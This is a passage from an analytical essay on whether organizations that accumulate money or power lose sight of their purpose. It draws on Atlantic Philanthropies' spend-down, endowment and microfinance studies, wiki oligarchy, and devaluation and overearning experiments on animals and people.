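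Of these cases, Atlantic most resembles a coalition with a deferred purpose. It adopted its first formal mission statement in March 2003, 21 years after Feeney's first gift. It had made grants throughout that time, about $100 million in 1995 and close to $400 million in 1999, but Feeney followed opportunities as they came up and disliked setting limits in advance. Even the mission statement committed the foundation only to lasting changes that would improve the lives of disadvantaged and vulnerable people. Proscio remarks that a foundation meant to last forever could have adopted the same text.

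Feeney wanted to give the money away while he was alive. He handed his colleagues an 1889 essay by Andrew Carnegie, whose own charities are still running. The essay warned that the real wishes of people who leave their fortunes to good causes are often thwarted. Atlantic's trustees also worried that future leaders would distort the mission, and they thought permanent foundations tended to become rigid. They wanted to make larger grants than a permanent foundation can afford. One staff member argued that the benefits of a good project might compound faster than money in the bank, which uses the two investors' argument from the essay on strategy stealing as a reason to spend. A trustee admitted that nobody had ever shown, with evidence, that a big grant today is worth more than five smaller ones later.

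For years the plan to close the foundation was informal. In October 1999, Feeney read the board a 200-word memo suggesting grants of $450 million a year and a lifespan of 20 to 30 years. The trustees agreed but held no formal vote. John Healy, who became chief executive in 2001, looked at the accounts and told the board that it was spending the foundation down without having decided to. At a workshop in January 2002, the trustees planned to spend $400 million a year and to keep the foundation open until at least 2016.

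Atlantic's endowment was then about $4 billion, and the planners assumed a return of 5.6%, or $224 million in the first year. By a rough calculation, the foundation could have given away $200 million a year, the usual 5%, without ever running out of money. At $400 million a year, it would run out after about 15 years. Once the trustees had committed themselves to the higher figure, closing needed no further decision, while staying open would have required cutting the grants. Unlike most organizations that accumulate money, Atlantic emptied its fund by carrying on as usual.

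The closing date moved earlier as the plan took shape. Feeney had suggested closing in 20 to 30 years, the workshop settled on 15 to 18, and the trustees stated 12 to 15 in March 2003. An organization that was starting to hoard its money would be expected to move the date later.

Atlantic's managers had more trouble with spending too much. According to a September 2005 slide for the board, there was "NOT MUCH" room left for grants outside the budget. Feeney thought it was better to spend too quickly and boldly than too slowly. In 2008, commitments exceeded the budget by more than $100 million, just as the financial crisis hit. The managers responded by limiting annual payments to just under $550 million in 2009, with the limit falling to $400 million by 2012. They tracked the fund in a spreadsheet, and when it strayed too far from its planned path, they adjusted the size of future grants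 without changing the date.

A closing date also changed how the foundation had to invest, because it would soon have no time to recover from a bad year. From 2003 it moved money out of shares and into funds that aimed for steadier returns. Late in 2006 its investment committee agreed to sell its remaining shares, bonds and commodities, worth nearly $750 million. Some observers thought this was premature. During the financial crisis the endowment lost 16% from peak to trough, while many similar institutions lost twice as much.

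In 2007 Harvey Dale, a trustee and Atlantic's first chief executive, made the most tempting argument for continuing. He pointed out that investments which are hard to sell quickly often earn more, so Atlantic could give more to charity by keeping them and passing them to other institutions when it closed. Another trustee called this "shadow perpetuity". Dale may well have been right about the returns, but his argument for keeping part of the fund intact would have applied equally in any other year. The board was sceptical and took no action, and the managers kept preparing to turn the fund into cash.

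Atlantic also dealt directly with staff's dependence on the organization for their living, which Michels thought was the decisive problem. It had 124 employees at its peak in 2010, according to The Atlantic Philanthropies' *Atlantic by the Numbers*, and 56 by the end of 2014. *Harvest Time for the Atlantic Philanthropies* (Proscio, 2014) describes how managers gave every employee a projected leaving date. Before that, some had wondered each morning whether they would be told to pack that day, and one employee called it a relief to have the matter settled. Every employee also received severance pay, training and career advice. Departing staff could apply for fellowships, in which Atlantic paid all or part of their salary for up to a year at another organization doing related work.

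ThinkAdvisor (2012) reported that in July 2012 The Atlantic Philanthropies still had $2.2 billion, including $1.3 billion it had not yet awarded. It made its last commitments in 2016 and closed in September 2020, when Feeney was 89. In total, it gave away over $8 billion in more than 6,500 grants.

Atlantic originally planned to wind its programmes down gradually, but the board later decided to finish with a burst of large grants. The largest set up the Atlantic Fellows, a network of programmes for future leaders that would outlast the foundation. Nonprofit Quarterly (2016) noted that, as the end approached, Atlantic was concentrating on how its work would continue afterwards. It also cited Francie Ostrower's survey of 850 foundations, in which those with a limited life were hard to tell from the rest. So a closing date alone may not much change how a foundation behaves. The new programmes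 could also drift from their purpose in time, though Atlantic no longer exists to benefit.

Some of what made this possible would be hard to copy. Feeney was alive, the trustees revered him, and he wanted to see the results. A coalition that plans to wait a century can't rely on a living founder. Atlantic also had no rivals. If another foundation had been growing at 10% a year and trying to undo Atlantic's work, Dale's argument might have sounded much stronger. The record is better evidence that Atlantic emptied its fund on time than that it served its purpose, because that purpose was broad enough to cover almost any charitable grant.

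### Why striking cases can't give a rate

The printers had a large organization without a permanent ruling group, which is enough to refute Michels's claim that his law has no exceptions. Atlantic gathered billions before it had a formal purpose and then spent them on time, so organizations that accumulate money don't inevitably lose the will to spend it. The Townsend clubs show that an organization can outlive most of the support for its goal.

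Case histories are also useful for showing how something happened. The SPD's leaders sent their money to Zurich because they feared a ban, a reason that a table of membership figures would not reveal. Atlantic's minutes record what people argued for and what the board did about it. Such evidence helps in choosing safeguards, even when nobody knows how often they will be needed.

The cases provide almost no evidence of how often organizations lose their purpose, because scholars mostly picked them for being remarkable. Lipset studied the printers' union, to which his father belonged, because it seemed to break Michels's law. Atlantic commissioned a series of reports on itself because it was the largest endowed institution ever to spend everything and close.

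Published histories can badly mislead readers about how often organizations lose their purpose. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 organizations lose theirs, and that scholars write about half of those but only 2% of the other 900. They will publish 50 studies of organizations that lost their purpose and 18 of organizations that kept it. Someone who read all 68 would conclude that about three-quarters of organizations lose their purpose, when the true figure is one in ten. If scholars preferred to study organizations that kept their purpose, readers would underestimate the figure instead.

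Organizations that achieved their aim and then dissolved are the most likely to be missing from these histories. Sills mentions two, the Sons of Liberty and the Committees of Correspondence, which opposed British rule in America. He listed them among the organizations that had not yet been given the kind of historical study that the Townsend movement and the temperance union had already received.

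## Statistical studies of organizations that accumulate

Statistical studies can include ordinary organizations that nobody would write a history of. Researchers have studied universities, charities, lenders and wikis this way, often hundreds at a time. Most had to rely on figures the organizations already reported, such as money held and paid out, which can be the same whether an organization is saving for a later purpose or hoarding.

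### Why universities hold endowments

An endowment is a fund that an institution invests so that it can live partly off the returns. In *Why Do Universities Have Endowments?*, Hansmann (1990) asked why universities, which exist to educate people, don't spend their gifts on education at once. He found several respectable reasons. An endowment can cushion a university against hard times, protect its scholars from outside pressure, help preserve its reputation and pass on the present generation's values.

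Hansmann thought the usual spending rules fitted most of these reasons badly, and that universities often treated the endowment as "an objective in its own right". This closely matches Merton's description of goal displacement. Rosen and Sappington (2016), in *The Impact of Endowment Shocks on Payouts*, cite an earlier example of this attitude, a 1922 treatise whose author called an endowment "sacred" and held that nobody should dip into it for any purpose.

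Hansmann offered no statistical test, and David Swensen, who ran Yale's endowment, was among those who disputed his conclusions. But the reasons he listed lead to predictions. If the endowment is a cushion, a university should draw on it more heavily when other income falls. The economist Robert C. Merton, a son of the sociologist, formalized this idea. If the aim is fairness between generations, as the economist James Tobin argued in 1974, payouts should change little from year to year, and gains and losses should affect them equally.

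### What universities do after a loss

In *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks*, Brown, Dimmock and colleagues (2014) tested both predictions using the records of about 200 American universities that grant doctorates. The data cover 1987 to 2009, including the crashes of 2001–02 and 2008–09, though the payout data start in 1993.

Most universities have a written rule, typically to pay out 5% of the endowment's average value over the past three years. Suppose an endowment is worth $80 million, $90 million and $100 million at the start of three successive years, and then falls to $80 million. The three-year average is $90 million, so the rule requires a payout of $4.5 million, which is 5.6% of the endowment's current value. The rule therefore raises the payout rate after a loss, so a university can pay out less than the rule requires and still pay out a larger share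 of its endowment than it did the year before.

Brown and colleagues found that universities roughly followed their endowment payout rules after gains but paid out less than the rules required after losses. In the 2012 revision of their working paper, a 10% loss was associated with payouts about 8% lower in the same year, while a 10% gain had no clear effect. Among the 69 endowments whose exact rule they knew, a loss equal to a tenth of the university's annual budget pushed the payout rate about half a percentage point below what the rule required.

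This result fits neither theory. Under Tobin's theory, universities would treat gains and losses the same way, and a university using its endowment as a cushion would pay out more in a bad year. Payouts also did not reliably rise when government funding fell.

The law might have forced the cuts, since for much of this period it barred universities from spending from a gift that had fallen below its original value. Brown and colleagues estimated which gifts this rule would have frozen and found almost the same result after accounting for the rule.

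They then tested whether anyone cared about the endowment's size for its own sake. A new president probably doesn't want a reputation for having shrunk the endowment. When the endowment was within 10% of its value on the president's arrival, a loss equal to a tenth of the budget lowered the payout rate by about 0.46 percentage points. There was no clear effect at other universities. The starting value has no bearing on how much teaching students need, so a university that was saving for their sake should ignore it. The finding is therefore the study's best evidence of hoarding, although only 12% of the observations were that close to the starting value.

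University presidents have a financial motive to accumulate, because their pay tends to rise with the endowment. *Paying Managers of Complex Portfolios* reports a similar pattern for the people who run the investments, and finds that it is stronger for their bonuses. In effect, these universities pay people partly according to the size of the endowment, though larger portfolios may need more skilled managers.

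Even taken at face value, the hoarding is mild. A university that valued its endowment only for its own sake would pay out nothing, but a cut of 0.46 percentage points from an average payout rate of 5.2% leaves about 91% of the payout intact.

The effects on staff look larger. Compared with universities that had smaller losses, those that lost a tenth of their budget had 2.9% fewer tenured and tenure-track faculty in the same year, and the number fell by another 6.1% the next year. They also had 6.5% fewer support staff, but no fewer administrators.

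Lost payouts don't seem enough to explain cuts this deep. Under a 5% payout rule, an endowment loss equal to a tenth of a year's budget eventually costs a university about 0.5% of its budget each year. Universities may have cut jobs because they expected worse to come. It's also unclear how much the cuts hurt. Pu (2025) studied two decades of hiring at top sociology departments and found that hiring responds to changes in endowment income, but saw little evidence that steadier hiring would have led to better hires.

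### The same question with a different definition of a loss

Rosen and Sappington studied over 700 universities and colleges across the same years and reached the opposite conclusion. They objected that Brown's team had counted any positive return as a good shock, so a university with all its money in a certificate of deposit paying 3% would have had a good shock every year. Three-quarters of the observations were good shocks, and the bad ones came mostly from the two crashes, so the study compared disastrous years with a mixture of excellent and mediocre ones.

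Instead, they forecast each endowment's value from its values in the previous two years and treated the difference between the forecast and the actual value as the surprise. Neither good nor bad surprises had a clear effect on payouts in the same year, but an unexpected 10% change in the endowment moved the next year's payout by about 13% in the same direction. The estimates for good and bad surprises were almost identical, whereas a hoarder would have cut payouts more after a bad surprise than it raised them after a good one. When Rosen and Sappington applied the original definition of a surprise to their larger sample, the difference between gains and losses was not statistically significant (p = 0.24).

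But their estimates are imprecise. By the usual 95% standard, an unexpected 10% loss might reduce the next year's payout by 1% to 25%, so they could have missed a moderate difference between gains and losses. Most of the institutions they added also have fairly small endowments, which may matter less to a president's standing. And they didn't test the result about the president's starting point, which is harder to explain away than the other evidence. Still, they seem right to call the evidence for hoarding fragile, because it depends on which universities are included.

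A payout also doesn't show what the money was spent on. Bulman (2025), in *The Effect of Endowments on Access to Selective Colleges and Universities*, studied spending at 201 private institutions from 2003 to 2023, comparing those of similar rank whose investments happened to do better or worse. The institutions kept nearly all of a good return in the endowment and spent more in later years as the endowment grew. Doubling the endowment raised core spending by 23%, or about $15,000 per student.

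The richer institutions didn't enrol more students, though. They became more selective and rose in a widely read ranking, and their share of Black, Hispanic and American Indian students fell by about five percentage points for each doubling. In surveys, universities say that about half of their endowment income goes to financial aid. Bulman estimates that aid received only about 17% of the extra spending, and that higher list prices largely cancelled out that aid.

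These institutions' mission statements stress access and diversity, and by that standard they spent the money without achieving their purpose. If their purpose was to teach about the same number of students as well as possible, they may have served it quite well, but a payout rate would be the same in either case.

### Charities that hold more than they seem to need

Core, Guay and Verdi (2006), in *Agency problems of excess endowment holdings in not-for-profit firms*, studied American nonprofits with larger endowments than their circumstances seemed to call for. They considered three explanations. The organizations might be saving to expand, donors might watch them so closely that they could be trusted with more money, or managers might be serving themselves, which economists call an agency problem.

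Most of the excess endowments persisted, and the organizations that held them didn't increase their programme spending or investment any faster than others did, which suggests they weren't saving to expand. Good oversight also seems an unlikely explanation, because these organizations spent less on their programmes and paid their executives more. Core and colleagues concluded that managers' interests best explained the excess endowments.

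The conclusion depends on measuring need correctly. Two theatres might have the same income and number of seats, but one might need a new roof in ten years. If the data don't include the age of roofs, the theatre that saves for the repair will appear to have an excess endowment for a decade.

*A Replication of "Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-profit Firms"* (Calabrese and Gupta, 2019) found, like the original study, no link between excess endowments and growth in programme spending. Unlike the original, it found that persistent excess went with growth in fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment. This growth could mean that a charity had carried out a deferred purpose, for example by saving for years and then building a clinic, or that it had lost its purpose and built a grander headquarters.

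Self-serving managers also don't quite fit Merton's idea of goal displacement, in which a means becomes an end. A director who keeps reserves high to protect a salary still treats the money as a means, though to a private end. This undermines the charity's purpose, as goal displacement does, but better oversight might correct it. Oversight would do less about a director who sincerely believed that the charity existed to hold a large reserve.

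### What a legal minimum changes

Lawmakers have also struggled to tell reserves from hoards. Rosen and Sappington describe how American law once allowed action against a private foundation whose holdings had become "unreasonable", and left the courts to decide what that meant. In 1969 Congress instead required foundations to pay out at least 6% of their assets a year. Since 1981 the minimum has been 5% of net investment assets, whatever the foundation's income. The rule applies to foundations that mainly give grants. Universities and foundations that run services themselves are exempt because they may have a payroll to meet.

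A payout floor guarantees some spending every year, but it doesn't make a foundation spend all its money. Suppose a foundation with $100 million pays out 5% at the start of each year and earns 7% on the rest. After 20 years it will have about $139 million. If prices rise by 2% a year, that will buy nearly as much as the original $100 million did. Atlantic Philanthropies emptied its fund because it chose to pay out much more than 5% a year.

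The payout floor's effect on foundations is harder to measure directly, because it covers nearly all grant-making foundations and leaves few similar ones to compare them with. Data on universities suggest how much a similar floor might change. In Rosen and Sappington's sample of universities, which had no legal minimum, the median payout rate was 4.9%, and a quarter of the observations were below 4.1%. A 5% floor would therefore have required a higher payout in slightly more than half of the observations, but in about half of those cases the increase would have been less than one percentage point.

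The payout floor also makes hoarders harder to detect, because a foundation that values money for its own sake and one that is saving for a later purpose will both pay out the minimum. A floor also doesn't determine what the money is for. Bulman doubts that making universities spend more would widen access unless the law also rewarded spending on access.

Some rules limit how much an organization can spend. *Why Are University Endowments Large And Risky?* (2015), by Thomas Gilbert and Christopher Hrdlicka, models universities that choose between investing in financial markets and in their own projects. With a 7% legal limit on payouts, the model produces endowments about as large as real ones without assuming that anyone values an endowment for its own sake. The limit has little effect on universities that place no value on their own projects but harms those that do.

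Politicians have recently preferred taxes. Tait (2025) returned to Hansmann's question in *Revisiting Henry Hansmann*, while some politicians were proposing to raise the tax on certain endowments from 1.4% to 21%. A tax on investment returns makes both hoarding and saving more expensive.

### Lenders that move to richer customers

Microfinance institutions lend small sums to people whom ordinary banks won't serve. Many try to make a profit so that they can grow and reach more of the poor. Critics worry that profit becomes the aim and that the lenders move to richer customers, a change they call mission drift. Researchers usually measure it by average loan size, assuming that poorer people borrow less.

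Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance Mission Drift?*, used 11 years of data on lenders that rating agencies had assessed in many countries. Average loan size had not increased in the industry as a whole, and lenders had not moved towards cities or towards lending to individuals instead of groups. But loans did tend to get larger when a lender's average profit or average costs rose.

The finding about costs suggests an explanation other than greed. A $100 loan takes nearly as much work to arrange as a $1,000 loan, so a lender with high costs may need to make larger loans to survive. Mersland and Strøm therefore recommend that lenders concentrate on efficiency.

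*Mission Drift in Microfinance* (2009), which covers 600 lenders in 84 countries in 2007, is less reassuring. It reports signs of drift among lenders that were commercializing rapidly, whose average loans grew as they took on wealthier clients. Both studies could be right, because an industry's average loan size can stay flat if new lenders start with very small loans while older ones shift to wealthier clients. Drift among the fastest commercializers also may not show up in industry-wide figures.

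Average loan size is a poor measure of purpose. Armendáriz and Szafarz (2011), in *On mission drift in microfinance institutions*, argue that mission drift is hard to distinguish from cross-subsidy, in which profits on large loans pay for small ones. For example, a lender with 1,000 loans of $100 each might add 200 loans of $1,000 and use the profit on these to make another 500 small ones. Its average loan would rise from $100 to about $206, which looks like drift, but it would serve 50% more poor borrowers. The average would also rise if the same poor borrowers repaid their first loans and qualified for bigger ones.

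A better study would count how many poor clients each lender served each year. This would be more expensive, because lenders know more about how much they have lent than about how poor their borrowers are.

### Who runs a growing wiki

In *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, Shaw and Hill (2014) tested Michels's iron law on 683 wikis, websites that volunteers write and edit together. Wikis keep detailed records of who did what, so the researchers could measure how participation and authority changed as the number of contributors grew. They found that oligarchy increased with the number of contributors, as Michels had predicted.

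This sample is far larger than a single printers' union. Few of the volunteers depend on a wiki for their living, so the fear of losing a salary can't explain the result. Oligarchy seems to develop with weaker incentives than Michels thought necessary.

Some of the pattern has innocent explanations. A larger wiki attracts more vandals, so its administrators have more to police, and an established one may need fewer new administrators for each new contributor. The study also measured only who was in charge, so all 683 wikis could have become oligarchies without any of them losing its purpose.

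### Telling reserves from hoards in the data

The studies that come closest to separating saving from hoarding look at a moment when savers and hoarders should act differently. The work by Brown's team is the most informative of these, despite the doubts about it, because a crash is one of the occasions an endowment is supposedly for, and researchers can compare a university's written payout rule with what it did. The team's work also uses the president's starting point, which should matter only to someone who cares about the size of the fund. The obvious next test would combine that starting point with Rosen and Sappington's definition of a surprise, using the same universities.

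Core's team had no such moment to study. They could show that some charities held large reserves year after year, but a charity insuring itself against a rare disaster would also do that. Average loan size has another weakness as a measure, because it can rise while a lender does more of what it was set up to do.

The table gives the tally.

| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | About 200 US doctoral universities, 1987–2009 | Supports mild hoarding |
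| Rosen and Sappington | Over 700 US universities and colleges, 1987–2009 | No hoarding found |
| Bulman | 201 US private colleges and universities, 2003–2023 | Money spent, access not widened |
| Core and colleagues | US nonprofits with excess endowments | Supports managers' self-interest |
| Calabrese and Gupta | Replication of the study above | Mixed: programmes don't grow, fixed assets do |
| Mersland and Strøm | Microfinance lenders in many countries, 11 years | No drift overall, but larger loans with higher profits and costs |
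| *Mission Drift in Microfinance* | 600 lenders in 84 countries, 2007 | Drift among rapid commercializers |
| Shaw and Hill | 683 wikis | More oligarchy with growth, purpose not tested |

Three of the seven studies that bear on purpose found signs of its loss, two found none overall, and two had mixed results. The count is only a rough guide, because some of the studies share data or methods. But if most organizations that accumulate money lost their purpose, more of the studies should have found signs of it. The results fit better with a modest tendency to hold on to money, which appears under some conditions and which many organizations resist.

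The organizations in these samples had all settled on a purpose. Universities teach, charities run programmes, and microfinance lenders know whom they mean to serve. Each has people who want its money now and will complain if they don't get it. A coalition that is still gathering power has few such people, so it may feel a stronger pull to keep accumulating than these organizations do. On the other hand, many endowments are meant to last forever, so a university that never empties its fund may be doing what its donors asked. A coalition that plans to spend everything one day would know it had failed if it kept the money forever.

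## Experiments on people and animals

A university's accounts record how much money it kept, but not what anyone wanted the money for. The devaluation test is very hard to run on an organization, but researchers can run it in a laboratory. The idea they test is much older than the experiments.

In the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill wrote that money is worth only what it will buy, yet people often want it for itself, and "the desire to possess it is often stronger than the desire to use it". The desire for money can keep growing while the desires that money was meant to satisfy are fading. He thought much the same of power and fame, except that these also bring some pleasure directly.

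Mill thought the process was sometimes good. He believed that people come to love virtue in the same way, first for what it brings and later for itself, and he wanted them to. A group that gathers power might likewise be safer if its treasurer came to value honest accounts for their own sake.

Mill held that a miser desires money for its own sake, and also that people desire nothing except happiness. G. E. Moore called this a contradiction in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). Mill had argued that money becomes part of the miser's happiness. On that view, a miser who dies rich may have got what he wanted, but the people a charity was set up to feed gain nothing from its treasurer's pleasure in a large balance.

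### Allport's sailor and his miser

*The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (Allport, 1937) turned the idea into a general theory of adult motives. In one of Allport's examples, a man goes to sea to earn a living, becomes a wealthy banker, and still longs for the sea. In another, a miser who learned thrift when he was poor becomes more miserly after the need has passed. In a third, a businessman who has been secure for years works himself into ill health, and sometimes back into poverty, to carry on with his plans. Allport argued that the old motive explains how the new one began but no longer drives it, just as a seed no longer feeds the grown tree.

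He also collected experimental evidence. Rats that had learned a task because they were hungry often kept performing it when they were full. In another study, a researcher irritated rats' ears to make them scratch. A month after the study began, the rats were still scratching far more than usual, although a microscope showed no remaining irritation. Factory workers who had sped up to earn a bonus kept up the faster pace after their employers withdrew the bonus.

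The psychologist William McDougall objected that if skills can turn into motives, people should feel a growing urge to walk or get dressed as they get better at it. Allport accepted that they don't, and narrowed his claim. He said that a skill drives people only while they are still mastering it, and that lasting interests such as art or science keep motivating people because nobody ever finishes them. He didn't apply this to money or influence, but there is always more of both to get. If he was right, a treasurer should become less attached to a strike fund with a fixed target than to one without a limit.

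Critics also complained that Allport had named the effect without explaining it, which seems fair. His examples include babies who keep throwing down spoons, people with phobias, and molluscs that keep burrowing in time with the tide after being moved to a laboratory. These probably don't share a cause. His everyday examples are also weak because the original motive may still be there. The miser may still be afraid of poverty, and the banker may miss being young. A devaluation test could rule that out if the old purpose had really gone.

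### Rats that keep pressing the lever

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) credits the standard devaluation test to Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson, who developed it with rats in the early 1980s. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets worthless to the rat, either by letting it eat until it wants no more or by giving it a drug that makes it feel sick after eating them. When the rat returns to the lever, pressing no longer produces pellets. If it did, the rat could learn from tasting them that pressing was no longer worthwhile. Without them, the rat has a reason to hold back only if it remembers that pressing the lever produced pellets and knows that it no longer wants them.

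Rats with moderate training press less once the food they earn loses its appeal, so they seem to press for the sake of the food. After long training they keep pressing anyway. In an experiment Adams published in 1982, rats that had made 100 rewarded presses cut back when he spoiled the food, but rats that had made 500 did not. Researchers still use the method. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) reports that briefly trained mice pressed less after drinking their fill of the flavour they had worked for than after drinking a different one.

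Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan (2005) offered an explanation in *Uncertainty-Based Competition Between Prefrontal and Dorsolateral Striatal Systems for Behavioral Control*. They proposed that the brain has two ways of choosing an action. It can think ahead to the likely result and ask how good that result would be now, or it can look up a stored value, a running estimate of how well the action has paid in the past. Looking up a stored value is quick, but the estimate changes only when the animal acts and sees what happens. A simple version of the updating rule is

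new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

where α sets how quickly the animal learns. Suppose that α is 0.1 and a pellet is worth 1. After 50 rewarded presses, the stored value of pressing is about 0.995. The experimenter now makes the pellets sickening, so that one is worth −1. The stored value is still 0.995, because the rat hasn't pressed the lever since. If pressing produced the sickening pellets, the value would fall below zero at the seventh press. In the actual test no pellets come, so each press has a reward of 0, and after seven presses the value is still about 0.48.

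Daw and colleagues thought the brain uses either stored values or thinking ahead, whichever is less uncertain. Early in training, stored values are based on little experience, so thinking ahead does better. Later, stored values become reliable, while thinking ahead is still prone to errors.

If this explanation is right, the overtrained rat keeps pressing the lever because its estimate of what pressing is worth is out of date, and it would soon stop if it tasted the result. So behaviour can survive a devaluation test without any change of goal. As with the collectors of train tickets, an outdated value could be told apart from a new terminal goal only after the agent had experienced the consequences for a while. A coalition that spends nothing until the end could act on an outdated estimate for decades, because nothing happens to correct it.

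Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, describe a rival account in which habits involve no stored value. Repetition ties a response to a situation, regardless of the reward the response once brought. They also point out that the test counts behaviour as a habit when it doesn't change, but an animal may fail to change because it is confused or hasn't learned which action brings which food. Animal studies are also often small, so they can easily miss a change that did occur.

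The rats' habits also depend on rather special conditions. They develop sooner when food becomes available after a certain time than when it depends on the number of presses. According to Watson and colleagues, they don't appear in animals that have learned more than one action, each with its own reward. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats received alcohol based on how many times they pressed. After at least 100 sessions, they still pressed less if they had just had alcohol than if they had just had sugar.

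A coalition that only gathers power resembles the rat with one lever, while one that also uses a little of its power along the way is more like the rat with two. The comparison is loose, but it is another small reason to think that using power regularly might help a group remember its purpose.

### Looking for the same habits in people

Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues seemed to find the same effect in people in 2009. Their 31 volunteers pressed keys to earn M&Ms and corn chips, 16 for one day and 15 for three. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant. When the task resumed, those trained for one day pressed less for the snack they were tired of, while those trained for three days kept pressing for it.

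De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce a training effect like this and failed each time. In one attempt, 74 Cambridge students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some practised twice with each signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the shock from one wrist. Longer practice didn't make people more likely to keep pressing the pedal that had protected that wrist.

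Two of the attempts copied Tricomi's experiment closely, with 64 people in New York and 51 in Amsterdam. In New York, the one-day group pressed about 1,900 times on average during training and the three-day group about 8,600 times. Both groups then pressed more for the snack they still wanted and less for the other one. The three-day group cut back slightly more on the unwanted snack, by 0.40 presses a second compared with 0.24, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

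*Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* (2019) also reports that five times as much training in a single session made no difference to people's habits. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) describes a different test, in which the reward no longer depends on the action, and finds no effect from three days of training either.

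Separate teams led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera repeated Tricomi's experiment and also found that three days of training had no more effect than one. But most people in both groups had barely changed their behaviour after eating their fill. The teams concluded that one day of the task is enough to form a habit, so longer training can't show a further effect.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the food, since they didn't have to eat it during the test and might have been earning snacks for later. So they replaced the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds that stood for real money, and after training told participants that one of the two would now cost them money. Among the 107 students in the main analysis, longer training again did not produce stronger habits. About 77% of the three-day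 group were in the cluster that clearly adjusted to the change, compared with 56% of the one-day group, which is the opposite of what a habit theory predicts.

People who went on pressing also tended to rate the penalized prize as more pleasant, which suggests some had misunderstood the announcement. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found a similar link in the data from Pool's and Gera's teams, although the correlations were weak. Their explanation seems more likely than instant habits, and it is a useful warning for anyone applying a devaluation test to an organization. If an organization carries on after its purpose seems to have gone, some of its members may not believe that it has.

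The most promising positive result comes from outside the laboratory. Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, gave people a phone game in which they could visit a planet at any hour to look for gold worth real money. Each visit cost one unit of gold, and about one in three turned up 15 units. On the third day for some players and the tenth for others, players learned that their warehouse was full. They could still look for gold that day, but they would pay for each visit and keep nothing they found.

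This is fairly close to hoarding, since the players were free to stop and had no use for more. In the study's statistical model, visits fell by about 88% from the day before among players with short training, and by 72% to 77% among those with long training. So longer training made players slower to stop, but even those players gave up most of their visits. But when the researchers scored each player separately, the average scores after short and long training were almost the same. Players may also have made some visits to stay in the study, which required them to enter the game at least five times a day.

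Oh and Collins (2025), in *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, found a training effect that lasts about a second. People learned which keys moved a figure through a maze, practising either 200 or 600 times. They then learned a version with some of the keys swapped, and finally switched between the two. In early responses, roughly half a second to a second and a half after the signal, those with more practice mistakenly used the older version's keys more often. By two or three seconds, most of the difference between the groups had gone, because people had corrected themselves.

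Long training can therefore produce habits in people, but the effect seems to show mainly when they have to act quickly or aren't paying much attention. A board that meets four times a year to discuss its reserves has time to think, so if it keeps adding to them after reading and debating the accounts, this kind of habit is probably not the reason.

### Earning more than one can use

Christopher Hsee and colleagues studied accumulation itself in *Overearning* (2013), using an experiment in which earning too much was clearly a mistake and couldn't pass for saving. For five minutes, participants wearing headphones could listen to pleasant music or press a key to hear a harsh noise instead. A certain number of noises earned a piece of chocolate. In the next five minutes, they could eat what they had earned, but they had to leave behind any chocolate they didn't eat.

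Hsee and colleagues had people earn chocolate by listening to noise. Those who could earn it quickly expected to eat 3.75 pieces on average, but they earned 10.74 and ate less than half of them. Others had to hear many more noises for each piece, yet put up with about the same amount of noise in total. Hsee and colleagues concluded that people worked until they were tired rather than until they had enough, and called this mindless accumulation.

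People earned less when the experimenters prompted them to think about what would happen to their earnings, and a limit on earnings made people happier. The participants therefore don't seem to have become attached to the chocolate itself. They seem more like Selznick's busy officials, who might only need reminding of their purpose, than like Mill's miser, who would presumably resent the limit.

Boredom could explain some of the extra work, and so could a wish to please the experimenter, who had given people a key to press. Five minutes also left people little time to reconsider. But the finding about earning rates is harder to explain in these ways, and it matters for groups that gather power. If people decide how much to gather by how much effort it takes, a coalition that becomes better at raising money will overshoot by more instead of stopping sooner.

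The chocolate eaters could estimate quite accurately how much they would eat, so a reminder gave them a number to stop at. But a group that hasn't decided what its money is for can't estimate how much would be enough, and a reminder might only persuade it to keep accumulating in case the eventual purpose turns out to be expensive.

*Medium Maximization* (2003), an earlier paper by Hsee and colleagues, tested how points affect people's choices. People chose between a short task that earned vanilla ice cream and a slightly longer one that earned pistachio, and most chose the short task. For another group, the short task earned 60 points, which bought vanilla, and the longer one earned 100 points, which bought pistachio. The points had no other use. The larger number led many more people to choose the longer task, although most still said they liked vanilla better.

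Their paper also describes how points can hide diminishing returns. Suppose each hour of work earns another 100 points, but the prizes hardly improve after the first 300. Anyone watching only the points would think the fourth hour was as productive as the first. Money and membership figures could mislead a coalition in the same way if its second million supporters would help it much less than its first.

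The participants made a mistake about how to get what they wanted and had no reason to keep the points afterwards, so the experiment is weak evidence that means turn into terminal goals. It is better evidence for the problem Warner and Havens described, because it shows that a number can distract people from a purpose even when they know exactly what the purpose is and will receive the result within the hour.

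### What holding power does to people

Unlike money in a warehouse, power over people changes how others treat the person who has it. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that evolution may have shaped people to seek power sincerely for the good of the tribe and then use it for themselves. A challenger who believes his own promises is more convincing than a liar, so sincere belief could have spread even if challengers usually broke their promises. If so, people's feeling that they would use power well is poor evidence that they would. He concluded that people should follow a rule against cheating to seize power, even when they think it would benefit the tribe.

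Researchers can give power to some people at random and compare them with others. If the people given power act more selfishly, the reason can't be that selfish people were more likely to seek it.

In *Does Power Corrupt?* (1972), David Kipnis had students manage workers in another room. The workers were in fact imaginary, and all produced the same output. Some managers could raise or cut the workers' pay, transfer them or fire them, while others had only their title and persuasion. The managers with more power tried to influence the workers more often and thought less of their work. They were also more likely to credit the workers' effort to their own control, and less interested in meeting them.

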